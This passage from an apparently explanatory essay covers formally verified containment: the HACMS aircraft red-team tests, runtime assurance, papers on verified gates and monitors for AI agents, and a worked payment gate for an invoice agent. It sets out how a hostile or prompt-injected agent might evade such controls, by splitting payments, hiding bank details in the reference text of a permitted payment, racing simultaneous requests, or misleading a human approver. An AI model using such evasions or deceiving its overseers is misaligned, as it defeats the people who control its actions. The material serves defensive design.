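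*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's work on two aircraft: a modified commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests. Each aircraft had a flight computer for steering and a mission computer that communicated with the ground and ran a camera.

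A red team of professional penetration testers first attacked the original software and compromised the helicopter within an hour. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (Aviation Today, 2017) reports that they got into the quadcopter's camera software over Wi-Fi and used a memory flaw to reach the encryption keys. Overwriting the keys let them replace the ground station with their own and take control of the aircraft.

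The project team then rebuilt much of the software, using formal methods at several levels:

- **Operating system:** The mission computers ran seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that keeps programs in separate partitions and controls how they communicate. Machine-checked proofs show that its compiled code matches its specification and that it enforces this separation.
- **Programs:** The team rewrote critical functions in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors.
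- **Design:** The team modelled which parts could communicate and proved properties of the model. One was that the helicopter accepts a command only from a ground station with enough authority to give it.
- **Assembly:** A tool generated the final software from the model, so that the two would match.

The quadcopter's camera software remained unverified. It ran on Linux inside its own seL4 partition, much as a company might isolate an AI agent it can't verify.

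DARPA's *HACMS* says the red team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed, even though it had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. The team was then given access to the camera partition, as if it had already broken in there, and could not get out. The test was later repeated in flight with two pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

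Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks during the flight tests. In one, malware from an infected maintenance device in the helicopter's USB socket tried to spread from the data logger to other software and disable the camera. In the other, altered camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into restricted airspace. The final software stopped both attacks. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) dates the final demonstration to 9 February 2017.

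The verified software did not protect everything on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attacks compromised some of the helicopter's subsystems but could not affect its safe operation. According to Aviation Today, hackers might still interrupt the quadcopter's camera but could not reach its flight controls or encryption.

In its final report, the red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, announced that hackers at the DEF CON conference in August 2021 had also failed to break into the quadcopter. In April 2025, DARPA (2025) repeated that nobody had yet hacked the helicopter.

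DARPA also says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition, which goes further than the proofs. The tool that assembled the software was mostly unverified, and the helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without comparable proofs. The project team accepted VxWorks because the seL4 mission computer separated it from the outside world. The team also excluded radio jamming and attackers who had taken over an authorised user's identity.

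These results come from the agency that funded the work and the people who did it, but the red team's detailed access makes the results more convincing. They are good evidence that verified isolation can contain a hostile program. More recently, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its multi-drone coordination software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission while seL4 controlled all its input and output.

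### A simple controller that takes over

An aircraft controller can't just refuse a bad command and do nothing else, as a payment gate can, because the aircraft has to keep flying. Lui Sha's Simplex design therefore pairs a complex, unverified controller, which is normally in charge, with a simple, verified one. A verified switch monitors the aircraft and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the aircraft safe. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

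For example, suppose a drone must not cross a boundary, and its simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. From a speed *v* of 20 metres per second, braking takes

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} = \frac{400}{8} = 50 \text{ metres}.$$

The switch checks the drone ten times a second. Between two checks, an altered controller might accelerate towards the boundary, also at 4 metres per second squared. The drone would cover 2.02 metres and reach 20.4 metres per second, then need another 52.02 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to take over if the boundary is less than about 54 metres away. This calculation holds whatever the complex controller does, provided the brakes, the position sensor and the maximum acceleration are as stated.

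*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to planning. An untrusted model proposes several actions at once. An exact checker simulates them and stops at the first one that would break a hard constraint. The system then carries out the longest safe sequence that isn't too expensive, or hands the decision to a slower, trusted solver.

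To judge expense, the system estimates the remaining cost before and after the proposed actions. If those actions cost *g*, it accepts them when

$$g + V_{\text{after}} \le (1+\tau)\,V_{\text{now}},$$

where τ is the extra cost it will tolerate. Suppose the remaining cost is $100 and τ is 4%. A sequence that costs $30 and leaves an estimated $72 to pay comes to $102, which is below the $104 limit. If it left $80 to pay, the total would be $110, and the system would try a shorter sequence or call the solver. A poor estimate can make the plan more expensive but cannot make it unsafe, because the safety check doesn't use the estimate.

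Zhou and colleagues prove that the system never carries out an unsafe action, even if the model is hostile, provided that the checker is exact and the solver always has a safe action available. In a battery-scheduling test, one 12-billion-parameter model broke constraints in 98% of runs when it acted directly, and in none when the system checked its proposals. An attacker with full knowledge of the system also caused no violations, but the solver then had to make every decision, so using the model no longer saved time.

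The system can be faster than the solver alone. In a test that scheduled power plants, it was on average 2.96 times as fast, at 2.1% higher operating cost. The 2.96 is the mean of the speed-ups in individual runs, and total computing time fell by a factor of only 2.02. All the experiments concerned energy, where engineers can state the constraints as exact equations. The invoice agent has an even simpler fallback, since the company can hold a doubtful payment until a person reviews it.

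### Verified gates for AI agents

Three other papers apply the idea of a reference monitor to software agents. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the software that turns a model's output into actions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) defines a language for rules about an agent's actions and proves that a monitor can enforce them. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines a gate with a signed record of every action.

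| Approach | Property proved | Main assumptions | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | Every action the software carries out obeys the policy, whatever the model requests | All the agent's outside effects pass through the verified software | 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through it, once; no running cost reported |
| Alignment contracts | Every sequence of actions that the monitor allows obeys the rules | The monitor receives a correct description of each action before it happens | None measured |
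| Proof of execution | A record that passes the check reflects authorised actions only, unless someone breaks the cryptography or an assumption fails | The signing keys are safe, and only one component can make lasting changes | About 2.7 milliseconds per task |

Moon and Varshney treat the model as a procedure that might return any action. Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, must then confirm that the surrounding code obeys the policy whichever action the model returns. They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with only four kinds of action. The agent could read files in one folder, call tools on an approved list and take a limited number of steps. Language models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run to write the specifications and proofs, which Dafny then checked.

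The guarantee is stronger when the permitted actions are narrower. If one of them is "run any command", proving that the agent used only permitted actions rules out very little. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on larger frameworks with dozens of action types.

In David and colleagues' system, a contract sets five conditions for an action. The action's target must be in scope, its type must be allowed, no rule may forbid it, it must fit the remaining budget, and any declared disclosure must go to an authorised recipient. Their main example is an agent that tests a client's website for security flaws and may send at most 10,000 requests. When instructions on a malicious page lead the agent to try to send its findings to another site, the monitor blocks the request because that site is out of scope, regardless of why the agent made the request.

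David and colleagues also show why the monitor has to check actions as they happen. No program can correctly decide, for every tool, whether the tool would ever attempt a forbidden action. Someone could build a tool that runs an arbitrary calculation and attempts the forbidden action only if the calculation finishes. Judging all such tools in advance would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given calculation finishes, and that is impossible in general. A monitor can avoid the problem by waiting for the attempt and blocking it.

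The monitor also has to be placed where it can read the relevant details. Software that monitors encrypted network traffic may detect which bank the agent is contacting but not the amount or the payee. Even a well-placed monitor doesn't inspect everything, so an altered invoice agent could hide one supplier's bank details in the reference text of a permitted payment to another supplier.

Rhodes and Kang separate the component that plans an action from those that authorise it, carry it out and record it. Only one component has the credentials to make lasting changes, and it must record a change before making it. A validator later checks the signatures, the order of events and whether each action had permission. The chance that an attacker gets a false record past the validator is at most

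$$\epsilon_{\text{crypto}} + \epsilon_{\text{record}} + \epsilon_{\text{inputs}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}.$$

The first term in the bound is the chance that someone breaks the cryptography, which should be negligible. The other terms are the chances that an action goes unrecorded, that the record omits something the action depended on, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. If there is a 1% chance that someone leaks the payment credentials and uses them without leaving a record, the bound cannot be below 1%, however strong the signatures are.

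The delay matters most for short tasks. It raised the time for one simple action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, or 65.9%, but added only 4.4% to a batch of 50 tasks. The validator rejected every altered record in 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. However, it examines records after the event, so it can detect a payment that bypassed the gate but can't reverse it. Both authors work for AlphaBitCore, and they tested an early version on a single machine.

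### A payment gate for the invoice agent

The invoice company could put its gate on a separate machine and give the gate the only bank credentials. The agent can send the gate a request with an invoice number, account and amount, but cannot change its code or records. The gate sends the payment only if the amount is $10,000 or less, or if a member of the finance staff has approved that exact payment.

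If an attacker who has rewritten the model requests $48,000, the gate will block the payment. But if the attacker splits it into five payments of $9,600, the gate will send them all, because each is below the limit.

A cumulative limit makes splitting much less profitable. Let *T* be the total that the gate has sent to one account without approval in the past 30 days. The gate sends a further unapproved payment *a* only if

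$$T + a \le 10{,}000.$$

The gate accepts the first $9,600 payment but refuses the second, which would bring the total to $19,200. A short proof shows that *T* never exceeds 10,000. *T* starts at zero, and the gate accepts a payment only if the new total is 10,000 or less. A refused payment doesn't change *T*, and *T* falls when old payments pass out of the 30-day period. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for any requests an altered agent might make.

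The thief could still use several accounts. The company can prevent this with a list of approved payees that only finance staff can change. The table shows how much the company would lose within one month as it adds each check.

| What the altered agent requests | Limit per payment | With cumulative limit | With approved-payee list too |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of $48,000 to the thief | $0 | $0 | $0 |
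| Five payments of $9,600 to one of the thief's accounts | $48,000 | $9,600 | $0 |
| One payment of $9,600 to each of five such accounts | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| Five payments of $9,600 to a dishonest approved supplier | $48,000 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| A $4,000 payment to the wrong approved supplier | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The dishonest supplier could also repeat the fraud every month, collecting $115,200 a year in twelve payments of $9,600. To prevent this, the gate could check each payment against a purchase order that staff have entered in another system, and allow only one payment per order. The altered agent could then pay only for what the company had ordered, and only to the supplier the company had chosen, although it could still pay late or not at all.

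These checks also make more work for people. A supplier that sends a legitimate $4,000 bill every week would need approval for its third, because the total would reach $12,000. David and colleagues have not verified rules with a 30-day period, and leave limits over a moving period to a future extension. Their budgets keep a running total that never resets, so under them this supplier would need approval for every bill from the third onwards.

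Simultaneous requests can create another gap. If two requests for $9,600 arrive together and the gate checks both before recording either, the total is still zero at each check. The gate therefore has to finish processing one payment to an account before checking the next. Rhodes and Kang require this kind of ordering for actions that affect the same resource. Moon and Varshney's model leaves out simultaneous actions, so a proof in that model would not rule out this problem.

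An altered agent can also try to mislead the person who approves payments, for example by describing a $48,000 transfer as a routine refund. The approval screen should therefore take the amount and payee from the gate and show the agent's explanation separately, if at all. Each approval should apply to only one specific payment, so that the agent can't use it to pay a different supplier.

### Why a correctness proof rules out injected code

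The gate reads requests from an agent that may be hostile, so an attacker might try to take over the gate with a malformed request. In a buffer overflow, for example, a request is longer than the memory set aside for it, and the excess overwrites nearby memory. The attacker may then be able to make the gate run code of their choosing. There are many attacks of this kind, and researchers keep finding new ones.

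A proof of correctness can rule out code-injection flaws without listing them. Suppose the company has proved that, for every possible request, the gate never sends more than $10,000 without approval. If some request let an attacker run code of their choice, the attacker could send $48,000 without approval. That would contradict the proof, so no such request exists. Specialists in formal verification have long known this argument. It works even with a modest specification, as long as the specification forbids at least one thing that injected code could do.

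The person who writes the specification only has to state what the gate should do, without predicting how someone might attack it. Consistent with this, the HACMS red team found no memory corruption in the verified components.

The argument covers only attacks that give someone enough control to violate the specification. A proof about the payment amount alone would not rule out a flaw that let an attacker change the payee but not the amount, or one that revealed suppliers' bank details. The proof also has to describe the program as it runs, including how it uses memory. A proof about an idealised version in which requests always fit in the buffer would not rule out the buffer overflow.

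### Attacks on the gate itself

An intruder with administrator rights on the gate's machine could replace the gate with a program that the company's proof doesn't cover. Rechecking the proof each time the machine starts would help, unless the intruder has also replaced the checker.

The company can at least make the gate harder to replace than the agent. The gate's machine needs no browser, e-mail or code shell, and it can accept only payment requests. Because the gate rarely changes, remote attestation with an exact reference value is practical. The bank could also enforce its own limit using a system that the intruder can't reach.

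An insider with authority over the safety policy may not need to replace anything, because they could change the policy's limit to $100,000 and the supplier could then provide a valid proof for the new limit. The company should therefore require two people to approve any change to the policy, even if the proof checker accepts the new gate.

Hardware faults can also break the guarantee. A single flipped bit can add 65,536 to the stored limit, raising it from $10,000 to $75,536. The gate would then send $48,000 without approval while still running the code that the company verified. Moon and Varshney exclude hardware faults from their proof, as the developers of seL4 did from theirs. To reduce the risk, the company could use error-correcting memory, keep other people's programs off the machine, and run two gates on separate computers, requiring both to agree before the bank pays.

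### Gaps in the specification

A gate can meet its specification and still allow a harmful payment. If the specification treats amounts as plain numbers, a gate with a $10,000 limit will allow a payment of £9,600, which is worth $12,480 at $1.30 to the pound. A specification that covers only new payments would leave refunds and changes to standing orders unchecked, though these can move money too.

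The HACMS team deliberately assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it, because they did not want to restrict the military's use of its own aircraft. A company could similarly let its finance staff approve any payment, but it would then have no protection against a thief who logs in as one of them.

Automated checks can miss gaps in a specification. Moon and Varshney tested each specification by introducing errors and confirming that the proof then failed. In one experiment, a specification passed these tests even though it did not actually restrict the agent's main actions. It set a rule for a list of events, but the model of the agent never added anything to that list, so the rule was always true. The invoice company could make the same mistake by proving that every recorded refund is below the limit when its gate does not record refunds.
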